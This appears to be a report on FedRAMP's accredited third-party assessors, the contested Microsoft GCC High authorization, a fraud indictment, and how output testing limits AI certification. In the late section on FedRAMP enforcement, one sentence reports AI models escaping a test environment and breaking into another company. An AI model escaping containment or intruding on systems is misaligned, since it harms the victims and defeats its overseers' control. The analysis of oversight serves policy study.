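# Certifying AI systems with accredited independent assessors on the FedRAMP model

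## How FedRAMP accredits and uses independent assessors

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets the security review that a cloud service passes before US federal agencies use it. Private firms, known for most of the programme's history as third-party assessment organizations (3PAOs), do most of the testing. The cloud company under review chooses and pays its own 3PAO. As a safeguard, an outside body accredits each firm, examining its competence and impartiality before it may assess anyone and continuing to do so afterwards.

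FedRAMP's use of independent assessors is an obvious candidate for certifying AI systems because it gives a government inspectors it doesn't have to employ, though FedRAMP's assessors have a narrower job than the word "certify" suggests. Whether the arrangement would work for AI depends on whether assessors can judge how a model behaves and stay independent of the clients that pay them, and whether tests of a model's outputs can support a certificate.

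### Why the programme exists

In 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, began requiring agencies to move their computing to the cloud where feasible, renting servers and software over a network instead of owning them. Every agency is responsible for the security of the systems it uses, so ten agencies renting the same service might each have assessed it from scratch. OMB set up FedRAMP in 2011 to avoid this duplication, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs it. One firm assesses a service and the resulting file goes into a repository, where other agencies read it instead of commissioning their own tests. FedRAMP's first description of the assessor scheme called this principle "approve once, and use often" (FedRAMP, 2011); the later slogan is "do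 once, use many times".

Agencies reuse the files. *Cloud Security* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that there were 300 authorized services in April 2023. The 24 major agencies held 1,478 authorizations to use them, nearly five per service, up from 926 authorizations in July 2019.

Agencies share evidence about a service, but each one decides for itself whether to use it. A senior official at each agency, called the authorizing official, must accept the risk of using the service and sign an "authority to operate" that covers only that agency. According to FedRAMP's *Partners in the Authorization Process*, the first agency's signature is "not a government-wide risk acceptance".

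Five parties share the work. The cloud provider builds and documents the safeguards, and hires a third-party assessment organisation (3PAO) to test them. The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a non-profit body, accredits the 3PAO. The FedRAMP office at the General Services Administration writes the requirements, decides which accredited firms to recognise and reviews the finished file. The agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

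FedRAMP says in *Independent Assessment Services* that having the provider pay the assessor saves taxpayers money, and that using hired firms lets capacity grow with industry's needs without a large testing staff inside government. Neither is a reason to expect an assessor paid by the provider to be stricter.

### From contract to reassessment

On the agency route, a company that wants to sell its document-sharing service to federal customers first finds an agency willing to sponsor it. It may also hire a 3PAO for a readiness assessment, a preliminary check that the key technical capabilities exist and work in the live service.

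The company then finalises its system security plan, which lists the security requirements and describes how the service meets each one. These requirements, called controls, are specific safeguards, such as encrypting data in transit, written so that an assessor can check them. FedRAMP takes the controls from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Which controls apply depends on whether the harm a breach could do is rated low, moderate or high. About three quarters of the authorizations that GAO counted were at the moderate level.

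The 3PAO writes a security assessment plan with the agency's input, setting out the test procedures and rules of engagement. It then assesses the controls. FedRAMP's *3PAO Obligations and Performance Guide*, a training course that predates the 2026 rules, lists observation, interviews and manual testing as the methods. The team also scans the system for known vulnerabilities, and a penetration tester tries to break in. FedRAMP prescribes the types of attack, including attacks by one customer on another and by a customer on the system the provider uses to manage the service.

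The 3PAO puts its results in a security assessment report, with a workbook of test cases, a table of risks, the penetration test report, the scan data and the underlying evidence. The provider responds with a "plan of action and milestones" for tracking and addressing the weaknesses. The agency reviews the whole package, questions the provider and the 3PAO, does its own risk analysis and, if satisfied, signs the authority to operate. The FedRAMP office reviews the 3PAO's plan and report, the provider fixes what the office objects to, and the service is listed as authorized.

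The provider keeps sending its agency customers monthly and annual monitoring reports, and an assessor returns every year. Under FedRAMP's current *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) rules, for services assessed against the NIST catalogue, the assessor checks a core set of controls and any that failed the previous time each year, and every applicable control at least once every three years. Significant changes get a separate review, in which the 3PAO decides what needs retesting and tests it. FedRAMP's guide counts a change as significant if it affects the security state on which the official based the decision.

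In June 2026, FedRAMP renamed its approval to "certification". On the newer route, where FedRAMP makes the assessment decision itself, assessors no longer write a separate plan and report or give an overall recommendation. Agency sponsors can still ask for the older documents, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*.

### How a firm becomes an assessor

A 3PAO must meet an international standard, ISO/IEC 17020, and additional requirements specific to FedRAMP. The standard covers the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of inspection bodies in any field. IAS's *Understanding ISO/IEC 17020:2012* (2021), a course handbook from another American accreditor, gives the installation of medical gas piping in hospitals as an example of what such bodies inspect. It places inspection between laboratory testing, which yields objective measurements, and product certification, which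 involves some subjective judgement. Inspectors use professional judgement, but base it mainly on objective grounds. Assessing cloud security controls fits that description fairly well.

FedRAMP began with the 1998 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 and then used the 2012 edition for years. ISO published a third edition in March 2026 (ISO, 2026). Inspection bodies worldwide have three years to move to it, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a notice from the British accreditation body UKAS. A2LA lists both the 2012 and 2026 editions among the requirements of its 3PAO programme.

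The additions are in R311, a document that A2LA publishes and enforces. A new firm must spend at least a year in A2LA's Cybersecurity Inspection Body Program before FedRAMP will consider it. The firm needs a quality management system, so that it assesses every service in the same way, and it must pass a practical exercise. In the exercise, a team has four hours to check 20 controls for implementation or configuration faults, using a shortened security plan and a simulated cloud environment. If the year goes well, A2LA recommends the firm, and FedRAMP accepts or rejects the recommendation.

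Staffing rules apply to each assessment as well as to the firm. A full assessment needs at least a senior assessor, a junior assessor and a penetration tester, while two people are enough for a readiness assessment or for the simplest low-impact software services, as A2LA clarified in 2023. Work by people unqualified for their role does not count.

To keep its recognition under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) brought into force on 4 July, a firm needs a favourable surveillance assessment from A2LA every year and a full reassessment at least every two years. It has 75 days to correct any problems A2LA finds. It must report any foreign ownership or influence annually, and any change of foreign control within 48 hours. It must also complete at least two FedRAMP assessments every two years, a requirement FedRAMP aimed at companies that seek recognition without intending to assess anyone.

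When work falls short, FedRAMP's guide provides for escalating sanctions:

- **Consultation** is for minor deficiencies such as incomplete testing or poor documents. The firm meets FedRAMP and submits a corrective action plan within ten business days.
- **Remediation** follows repeated problems or a failure to carry out the earlier plan. FedRAMP labels the firm as "in remediation" on its public Marketplace and takes no new deliverables from it, for any client, until the FedRAMP director approves a formal plan.
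- **Revocation** removes the firm from the Marketplace. To return, it has to perform successfully in A2LA's programme for another year. A second revocation is permanent.

The provider that hired the assessor suffers too, because FedRAMP may invalidate its package or delay the review. This gives providers some reason to avoid the sloppiest assessors but no comparable reason to look for the strictest.

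### Independence on paper

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 classifies inspection bodies by how independent they are of the items they inspect. A Type A body is a third party that is not involved in designing, making, supplying or using those items. A Type B body is an in-house unit that inspects only for its parent organisation. A Type C body belongs to an organisation that may be commercially involved with such items, and it can inspect for outsiders if it keeps inspection separate from the organisation's other work.

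FedRAMP has admitted Type A and Type C bodies since 2011. According to FedRAMP's guide, most 3PAOs are Type A. The 2026 edition of the standard has only "Type A" and "Type non-A", so the label will apparently no longer distinguish an in-house inspector from an outside firm with a consulting business.

Many 3PAOs also sell consulting. FedRAMP has long accepted this, provided the firm does not advise on a system and then assess it. The 2026 rules require a gap of two years between advising on a cloud service and assessing the same service, unless FedRAMP publishes an exception for a pilot. The restriction applies to the service rather than the customer, so a firm could advise a company on its email product, assess the same company's storage product that year, and assess the email product two years later.

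During an assessment, the assessor may suggest ways to improve the provider's security or its evidence, unless doing so is likely to compromise objectivity. FedRAMP gives "if you implement it like this then you will pass" as an example of what an assessor cannot say. An earlier revision of R311 also addressed the conflict of interest that arises when an assessor uses tools it built itself. MeriTalk's *A2LA Updates FedRAMP Requirements Policy* reported that a 3PAO using such tools had to document how it would stay impartial, and that A2LA and FedRAMP would review the explanation.

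These rules are sensible, but none of them addresses the assessor's fee. FedRAMP's performance standards forbid assessments shaped by "provider demands" but supply no mechanism to prevent this, and a client that dislikes a finding can hire a different assessor the next year.

### What FedRAMP and GAO found

FedRAMP has complained about the quality of assessors' work, even though the assessors are accredited firms that A2LA regularly reviews. In RFC-0002, a request for comment on proposed changes to R311, FedRAMP said it had told 3PAOs at a strategy session in fiscal year 2024 that it kept receiving assessment documents that fell below its standards. There were problems with the quality of the documentation and with the accuracy and completeness of the testing, and providers had to resubmit their packages several times.

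To correct assessors' mistakes, FedRAMP offered training based on common problems in the documents it received. Assessors would study how to draw a system's boundary and data flows, recognise validated encryption, and interpret the NIST controls, as well as how multi-factor authentication works. The list for penetration testers begins with the difference between a vulnerability scan and a penetration test. These are standard topics. Multi-factor authentication is among the best-specified security requirements, yet firms with accredited quality systems still got it wrong often enough for FedRAMP to prescribe training on it.

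The 3PAOs had also complained about the cost of training junior staff, and the proposals try to satisfy both sides. Penetration testers would have to pass an individual practical exam for the first time. Senior assessors would need five years' experience and two professional certifications, and penetration testers would need two years and one certification. But junior assessors would need no certification, and the annual training requirement would fall from 32 hours to 24. Better-targeted training may make up for the lost hours, but requiring less of junior assessors is still an odd answer to a quality problem. It shows how the assessing firms' costs influence the standards they have to meet.

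GAO sent a questionnaire about the programme to six agencies and 13 cloud providers. Three providers reported trouble with 3PAOs. Two said that the assessors did not always fully understand the FedRAMP process and interpreted its requirements inconsistently, and one of these said that a 3PAO's reading of a requirement could raise its costs significantly. Another had difficulty finding a 3PAO that matched its "priorities and budget", which is a normal way to choose a supplier but slightly troubling when the supplier is an inspector. The sample was small, GAO did not treat it as representative, and providers have an interest in calling their assessors unreasonable. But the complaint about inconsistency matches what FedRAMP itself observed.

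Eight providers' estimates of the cost of an authorization ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million, but they counted different expenses. One estimate of about $367,000 covered only the 3PAO's bill, while a small business's estimate of $3 million included staff, contractors and rebuilding its infrastructure. Most agencies' estimates for sponsoring a service were between $69,000 and $400,000, and the highest was $706,000. GAO concluded that OMB lacked the data to tell whether FedRAMP was meeting its goal of reducing costs. Agencies and providers also complained of slow responses from one another and from FedRAMP, and four providers had found it hard to get an agency to sponsor them.

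### What the model takes for granted

This process depends on someone having written the requirements down. FedRAMP's original scheme is based on the international definition of conformity assessment, a demonstration "that specified requirements" are fulfilled. The 2026 rules go further and say that a requirement does not exist if an assessor cannot point to it in writing on FedRAMP's website. FedRAMP calls unwritten requirements "ghost rules" and tells assessors not to enforce them.

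The assessor also needs evidence. FedRAMP separates verification, which checks that the provider built what it documented, from validation, which checks that it works. In FedRAMP's firewall example, the assessor verifies that the rules blocking traffic are in place, preferably by watching how the provider deploys the configuration, and then validates that traffic is blocked. Assessors can use documents to find where to look, but FedRAMP's guidance on performing assessments warns that documents "cannot prove that a measure exists or works". FedRAMP's rules therefore ask for technical review beyond documents and screenshots, down to the underlying code where appropriate. If the provider cannot or will not show enough, the assessment stalls, as it did in the review of Microsoft's government cloud GCC High.

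A2LA can test a firm's competence for accreditation only because the profession broadly agrees on what a competent cloud assessor knows. Dozens of recognised certifications exist, and an exercise on 20 controls can be set because the right answers are known.

The system also has to stay close to what the assessor tested. Cloud services change constantly, but the provider can usually say which parts a change affects, and the 3PAO can retest them. Checking some controls just once every three years makes sense only if the system hasn't moved far from what was tested.

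### How a learned system differs

Conventional software consists of instructions that a person can read. For example, a firewall rule that closes a port is a line in a file. An assessor who reads that line, sends some traffic to the port and sees it blocked has good reason to expect that the firewall will block later traffic to that port too.

A large language model is a learned system. Its developer chooses an architecture and a training procedure, and an algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the training objective on a very large body of data. The model's behaviour comes from these weights. There is no complete specification of what it will do with each input, so the developer has none to give the assessor.

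Much of a cloud service built around such a model is still ordinary software, with user accounts, encryption and logs that a 3PAO can assess in the usual way. Requirements about the model's behaviour are harder to assess. One can write a requirement that the model must not help anyone make a nerve agent, but the assessor will find no component that corresponds to it the way the line in the file corresponds to the closed port. A separate filter in front of the model is such a component, though it is often a learned system too.

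The assessor must then rely largely on testing, which can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that an assessor sees no failures in *n* random requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is plausible at the usual 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. Ten thousand requests without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles ten million requests a day would fail three thousand times a day and still pass such a test about one time in twenty.

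Even that figure holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones. People who want a model to misbehave choose requests to make it do so, and a random sample of ordinary use does not represent those requests.

Assessments of conventional software also rely partly on sampling. Such software has bugs that nobody specified, and a penetration tester who fails to get in has not proved that there is no way in. FedRAMP accepts this limit because assessors also inspect the controls directly. For a model's behaviour, assessors have to rely mostly on sampling.

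FedRAMP's other assumptions also hold less well for AI systems. Further training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas, so a developer cannot reliably say which earlier test results still hold after an update, and testing only the parts that changed becomes much less useful. Expertise in judging models exists, but it is young and its methods change quickly, so an accreditor who wanted to set an equivalent of the 20-control exercise would first have to decide what the right answers are. Under FedRAMP's older guide, a 3PAO could end up in remediation for submitting a conditional recommendation, but an honest finding about a learned system is nearly always conditional on the inputs tried, the version tested and the effort spent.

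How much an assessor can find out depends on access. **Output-based assessment**, also called black-box testing, means judging a system only by giving it inputs and examining what it returns. Any customer can do this, though a developer can make it more informative by removing usage limits or switching off outer filters. **White-box access** means access to the model's internals, which are its weights and its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). An assessor may have white-box access without access to the training data and the developer's records, or the reverse.

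With white-box access, an assessor can use the weights to calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure, look in the activations for signs of something that does not appear in the outputs, or train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed behaviour comes back. But the assessor cannot read the weights as a 3PAO reads the firewall file, which is written in a language designed for people to read. The weights are a list of numbers, and working out what any group of them does is still a research problem.

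## Microsoft GCC High: assessors who could not see enough

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Office 365, the company's email, document and meeting software, for government bodies and defence contractors that handle highly sensitive information. FedRAMP took nearly five years to authorize it, and did so just after its reviewers wrote that they lacked confidence in their assessment of the system's security. Microsoft had hired two accredited 3PAOs to assess the service, and both had reportedly told FedRAMP in private that they couldn't get the information they needed.

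Most public information about the review comes from a March 2026 investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. Its reporters drew on FedRAMP's internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors. The records are good evidence of what FedRAMP's reviewers thought. The evidence for what the 3PAOs said about Microsoft is weaker, because it comes from one anonymous former reviewer, whose account one of the two firms disputes.

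### Five years of questions

The Justice Department brought GCC High into the government through FedRAMP's agency route. Microsoft hired a 3PAO, and the department did its own evaluation against the same requirements. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, then the department's deputy chief information officer, approved the service and soon deployed it. FedRAMP's public Marketplace listed GCC High as "in process", which was useful advertising for the service. The package reached FedRAMP's office in April 2020.

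The office should have had little left to do. But GAO had found around that time that some agency reviews were poor, and FedRAMP had authorized many of those packages with details missing. Its staff were now reading more carefully and asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams, which show each server that data passes through. FedRAMP requires services to encrypt data in transit so that anyone who intercepts it cannot read it. Reviewers can use the diagrams to look for stretches where the data travels unencrypted.

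GCC High covers many services, and Microsoft said that diagramming all of them was too challenging. The reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy. It omitted the information the reviewers wanted, which was where data is encrypted or decrypted along its route. FedRAMP then supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams still lacked this detail, and the reviewers never moved on to the other services.

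Microsoft blames FedRAMP's request for the missing detail. John Bergin, the company's liaison with FedRAMP, told ProPublica that something was always missing from the drawings because "there was no standard to draw them to". Microsoft says that providers had to guess how much detail to show, that it found other ways to share the information, and that it gave FedRAMP comprehensive documentation throughout. The complaint about standards is partly fair, and FedRAMP's 2026 rules now direct assessors not to enforce unwritten requirements. But members of the FedRAMP team said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail, and the template showed Microsoft roughly what FedRAMP expected.

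People familiar with Microsoft's technology offered another explanation, that the company had built its cloud services partly from decades-old code and its own engineers had struggled to map them. If they did, Microsoft may have had no adequate diagram to give. One FedRAMP reviewer compared the services to a "pile of spaghetti pies". Microsoft rejects the description, though it says it is continuously disentangling and hardening its systems.

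In summer 2023 Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into GCC, the cheaper, FedRAMP-authorized version of Microsoft's government cloud, and stole email from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. After a call from the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, concluded that he had its backing to hold Microsoft to the same standards as everyone else. In October he ended the GCC High review. He wrote that his staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with the company but still did not have the diagrams. Microsoft would have to start again to get an authorization.

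A reviewer explained the decision to the Justice Department by saying that the team had found a problem each time it managed to see inside one of the system's black boxes. Those findings are a good reason not to assume that the parts the team couldn't see had no problems.

The Justice Department sided with Microsoft. Two people who attended a meeting in December 2023 said Rogers backed Bergin there and criticised FedRAMP's work. She had approved the service herself, and without FedRAMP's approval she would have been the official answerable for a serious breach. Microsoft hired her in 2025. The company says there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and the GCC High decisions, and that she stands by her department's evaluation.

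Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in summer 2024 and restarted the review within about a month. A new team set aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. It reviewed only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found problems it called fundamental, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. The team wrote in its summary that it had "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". When reporters read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning" and said he would normally associate such language with a rejection. Microsoft says FedRAMP never gave it this feedback.

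FedRAMP authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions for continued oversight. In an attached cover report, it listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and told agencies to study the package and put their questions to Microsoft.

In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft's published reply, Paul Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". He wrote that long exchanges with reviewers are normal for a large service, and that the authorization meant GCC High had satisfied the applicable requirements, with plans of action for the remaining items. Such plans are normal, but they cover weaknesses that somebody has identified, so they do little about services that the final team never got to examine.

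### What the assessors said in private

FedRAMP knew that a 3PAO might hesitate to criticise the company paying it. According to ProPublica, FedRAMP encouraged the firms to tell its reviewers, in confidence, anything negative they were unwilling to raise with the client or put in an official report. The former reviewer said that Coalfire, Microsoft's first assessor for GCC High, and Kratos, which replaced it, both used this channel in 2020. Both firms said it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft for a sufficient assessment.

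Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them. Kratos stands by its official assessment and its recommendation of GCC High. It "absolutely refutes" that it would ever sign off on a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. It describes its talks with FedRAMP as collaboration on the review, not a back channel. Microsoft says it always responded to requests from Kratos and FedRAMP, that it knows of no back channel, and that its cooperation with auditors would have made one unnecessary.

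These accounts are partly compatible, since Kratos could have struggled for information in 2020 and later decided that it had enough. But FedRAMP's reviewers did not think Microsoft had supplied enough in 2023, and a new team reached the same view in 2024, so at the very least Kratos had a lower standard than they did.

FedRAMP thought Kratos should be pushing back on Microsoft more, so it put the firm on a corrective action plan, which can eventually lead to a 3PAO losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors additional training. If the former reviewer's account is right, training was an odd remedy, because the assessors apparently already knew what to ask for and could not get it.

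GSA told ProPublica that the arrangement "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" as long as the auditors are professionals who follow their contracts and ethical standards. It did not answer questions about the confidential channel, but said that an assessor with such a problem should report it formally as a finding so the provider has a chance to fix it.

Assessors should state their doubts in their official reports, but FedRAMP would hardly have needed a confidential channel if they had reliably done so. People who had worked with and for FedRAMP said that the channel brought out problems the government might never have heard about otherwise, but that its existence undermined the purpose of having independent assessors. It was also a poor substitute for a candid report because other agencies rely on the official file, which did not include the assessors' doubts.

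### Whether FedRAMP should have accepted the 3PAO's findings

Bergin argued that evaluating the security of cloud products was the job of 3PAOs such as Kratos, not FedRAMP. FedRAMP decides which firms may do this work, so if it was unhappy with one, it should have raised the problem with that firm. At the December 2023 meeting, he said that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" what the 3PAO and the Justice Department had found.

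This argument has some merit. A provider pays for a 3PAO because FedRAMP has recognised the firm as competent, and it is frustrating to spend years on a review that the firm has in effect already finished. But recognition is a judgement about a firm's general competence and impartiality, and it can't guarantee that every report is sound. If recognition made the findings binding, a provider choosing its assessor would also be choosing who made the final judgement on the evidence. FedRAMP also had a more specific reason for doubt in this case because, by the reviewer's account, the assessors had told it that they hadn't seen enough.

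Schellman, a 3PAO, has proposed a division of labour close to Bergin's, with more discipline for assessors. In the firm's *FedRAMP at a Crossroads* (2025), Matt Hungate, a principal there, agreed with FedRAMP that some 3PAOs do poor work. He pointed out that other compliance schemes review their assessors and disqualify those who fall short. He suggested that FedRAMP could do the same by overhauling A2LA's accreditation process or by introducing peer review like that of the American accountancy profession, where firms examine one another's work. The 3PAOs would then answer for the quality of their own assessments, agencies would still decide whether to accept the risk, and FedRAMP would no longer need its separate review. Hungate expected some readers to find this self-serving and said that it was not.

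Making assessors more accountable seems clearly right. Peer reviewers who read an assessor's working papers might notice that it had recommended a service without adequate evidence, and a firm that expected this review would have more reason to refuse to recommend one. But the GCC High case counts against the rest of Schellman's proposal. Kratos recommended the service and the Justice Department approved it, while FedRAMP's office, whose review Schellman would remove, documented that evidence was missing.

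The government has since moved some way towards Bergin's view. A 2024 White House memorandum called for FedRAMP to be able to validate providers' security claims itself, but GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to ensure that agencies have enough information to decide. The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency cut the programme early on, and by March 2026 it had roughly two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Agencies often lack the staff to do a thorough review themselves, so they now rely more on the 3PAO's report. GCC High arguably failed even the narrower test of giving agencies enough information, since the 2024 team wrote that the gaps in Microsoft's documentation impaired agencies' ability to make informed decisions about risk.

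### When a provider deceives its assessor

A criminal case now before a federal court in Washington concerns alleged false information, rather than the missing information that Microsoft's reviewers complained of. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025), in *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme*, announced that a grand jury had indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former manager at a Virginia contractor, on two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. Prosecutors allege that between March 2020 and November 2021 she claimed that a cloud platform had safeguards it lacked, hid the deficiencies from third-party assessors, and told others to conceal the platform's true state during tests and demonstrations.

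FedScoop's *DOJ says government contractor misled agencies about platform's FedRAMP compliance* describes a message, quoted by prosecutors, in which a colleague told Hillmer they had dodged the question of multi-factor authentication for now. She replied with a fingers-crossed emoji. The indictment doesn't name the contractor, but ProPublica identifies Hillmer as a former employee of the consulting company Accenture. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government after an internal review. Hillmer has pleaded not guilty.

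*United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer* had not come to trial by 17 June 2026. That day, Judge Loren AliKhan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia denied Hillmer's request for a detailed list of the false statements that prosecutors attribute to her. The judge found that the indictment, a disclosure letter and the evidence already handed over gave Hillmer enough information to prepare a defence.

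Prosecutors say Kratos was also the outside firm in this case, and that it identified more than 100 security controls and readiness requirements that the contractor had not implemented. The missing items allegedly included log-ins with hardware tokens and central collection of activity logs, which a firm can check for if it can see the system. These findings don't settle how Kratos handled Microsoft, but they make general incompetence a less likely explanation.

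Each obstruction count carries up to five years in prison, so a manager has a strong reason not to lie to a 3PAO. The threat helps much less when a provider answers slowly or incompletely, or doesn't know the answer. There is no public sign that prosecutors have brought a case over GCC High. AI developers could face the same penalties for falsifying test results if a certification scheme made its audits federal.

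### What went wrong, and what would recur for AI

According to the reviewers, neither the assessors nor FedRAMP ever had enough evidence about GCC High. For a cloud service, this problem can be fixed. Engineers wrote the software and data takes definite routes through it, however tangled, so someone with enough time could draw the diagram. Microsoft's decades-old code made this unusually hard, a difficulty particular to Microsoft. FedRAMP also knew its request was reasonable because Amazon and Google could provide the detail it asked for.

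Assessors of AI systems would have a worse problem with missing evidence. No developer can draw the equivalent diagram for a large language model, showing how any request leads to its answer, so an assessor who asked for one and got nothing could not tell whether the developer was being obstructive. Developers could also withhold evidence they do have, such as weights, training records and the results of their own tests, but a contract or law could require them to hand it over. The GCC High review suggests that the contract or law should name the items and set a deadline before an assessment begins.

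A provider's own description of its system can also omit something important. The Justice Department required anyone maintaining its systems to be a US citizen unless it granted a waiver. In 2025 it learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers based in China to service its government cloud, including GCC High. Microsoft's security plan had not mentioned foreign engineers, though the company says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice. An assessor who checks a system against such a plan may never think to ask about what it omits. An assessor could easily miss an omission in an AI developer's account of how it trained a model in the same way.

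It is less clear that payment by the client was to blame. It plausibly explains why the assessors took their doubts to FedRAMP privately instead of putting them in a report, and the same incentive would exist in any AI scheme in which developers hire their own assessors. But the Justice Department, which Microsoft was not paying, also approved the service, and FedRAMP eventually did too. If someone else had paid the assessors, they might have written a franker report in 2020, and the government might still have ended up with GCC High. The randomised trial of who chooses and pays the auditor is much better evidence of the effect of payment than any single case.

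By the end, FedRAMP could no longer refuse GCC High without disrupting the agencies and contractors that already used it. Agencies may use a service while FedRAMP reviews it, and other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that GCC High met federal standards. Pentagon contractors must use cloud products that meet FedRAMP's standards, and Microsoft sold GCC High to companies such as Boeing as a product that met them. As the review dragged on, contractors worried that they were out of compliance, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay. The 2024 team wrote that a refusal would affect multiple agencies already using the product, and judged a conditional authorization the "better value".

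That judgement may have been correct. Removing a department's email system is costly and risky, and Justice officials thought the cloud was an improvement on their old data centres. But that judgement meant that each year of delay weakened FedRAMP's position, while Microsoft kept selling the product. Microsoft still wanted the authorization, and Bergin complained that the delay was holding back sales, so FedRAMP had some leverage, but not enough to get the diagrams.

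FedRAMP has since taken a firmer line in other cases. In Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026), Waterman said that companies unable to fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly should not sell to federal agencies. He was speaking after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. That same summer, FedRAMP (2026) told providers that had failed to respond to a test of their security inboxes to send a corrective plan or lose their certification on 5 August. Rules are much easier to enforce when anyone can see whether a provider has complied, and a threat to remove a product is more credible when the government doesn't depend heavily on it.

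This kind of dependence seems likely to recur with AI. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the Trump administration's acceptance of AI offers from technology companies to the "free" security upgrades the government accepted after the cyberattacks of the early 2020s, which turned out to have a price. Dependence on Microsoft also remains a concern. In FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026), Christopher Marcum, a former White House policy official, argued that a recent Microsoft outage had shown how exposed the government is when it is locked in to one supplier.

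An agency might find it easier to replace a language model than an email system that holds years of its records, at least if it had built its software to work with several models. Replacing the model would get harder as staff built more of their work around its abilities. The government could also avoid part of the problem by limiting a new service to small trials until the review is over, which FedRAMP did not do with GCC High. This would work for a model that agencies have not yet adopted, but for models already in wide use, a certifier would start in roughly the position FedRAMP was in during 2024.

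## What FedRAMP checks when the cloud service is an AI model

FedRAMP already approves AI models for federal use, as parts of the cloud services that run them. Its assessors check how the company protects the data that agencies put into the service. They mostly don't check how the model behaves.

### A faster route for chatbots

In August 2025 FedRAMP began moving some AI services to the front of its queue. GSA (2025) announced the change, on the recommendation of FedRAMP's board and the council of agencies' chief information officers. It applied to chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria:

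- The service has business features such as single sign-on and permissions based on a user's role.
- It keeps customers' data separate, and nothing a model learns from training on a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission.
- At least five major agencies want it, or the council recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's main purchasing programme.
- It can meet the requirements of FedRAMP 20x within two months.

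Only the second of the five criteria concerns the model, and it is about where data goes. A chatbot could therefore have met all five even if it was often wrong or anyone could prompt it to misbehave.

The priority route gave the independent assessor no separate task, because the assessment took place under 20x, a faster process that GSA announced in March 2025. 20x relies mainly on measured outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, rather than the documented plans that are the main basis of the older process, Rev5, named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of controls. The indicators include "Restricting Network Traffic" and "Logging Changes", and providers write automated checks that repeatedly test whether they meet each one.

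The consolidated rules of June 2026 put both processes into one rulebook. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains, they also replaced the low, moderate and high levels with four classes. FedRAMP (2026) sets different requirements for each class under 20x:

| Class | Former level | Assessment by a FedRAMP-recognised firm | Automated checks per indicator |
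|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (transitional) | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | Required every year | At least one, recommended |
| C | Moderate | Required every year | At least two, required |
| D | High | Required every year | At least four, required |

A Class A applicant needs a recent approval under another scheme instead, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, for which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over several months. A chatbot company could therefore enter at Class A without hiring a FedRAMP assessor. Class D under 20x is still at the pilot stage.

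From Class B upwards, the assessor examines every indicator each year. It examines both the safeguards and the automated checks, since a check that measures the wrong thing can pass indefinitely. The assessor then summarises its findings, including any failures and disputes, for the provider to put in its file. FedRAMP makes the final assessment. FedRAMP (2026) uses "assessor" instead of "3PAO" because the old name caused confusion when the same firms also sold advice.

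FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened 20x applications for Classes B and C to all providers on 31 August, and set 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications. In November, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that Perplexity, which sells an AI search assistant, was the first company to complete the full process at Class C. The cybersecurity and compliance firm 360 Advanced was its assessor (360 Advanced, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT had been certified in the earlier pilot, and FedRAMP's Marketplace has marked pilot certifications separately since October.

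### What the certificate for ChatGPT covers

OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, which lets other software use its models, had received authorization at the Moderate level, now called Class C. The approved version is a separate product from the one businesses buy. Agencies' software must send requests to a dedicated government address, and OpenAI does not train models on these customers' data. An agency that already uses ChatGPT Enterprise cannot convert its workspace to the approved version, but OpenAI can move its users and their conversations to a new workspace.

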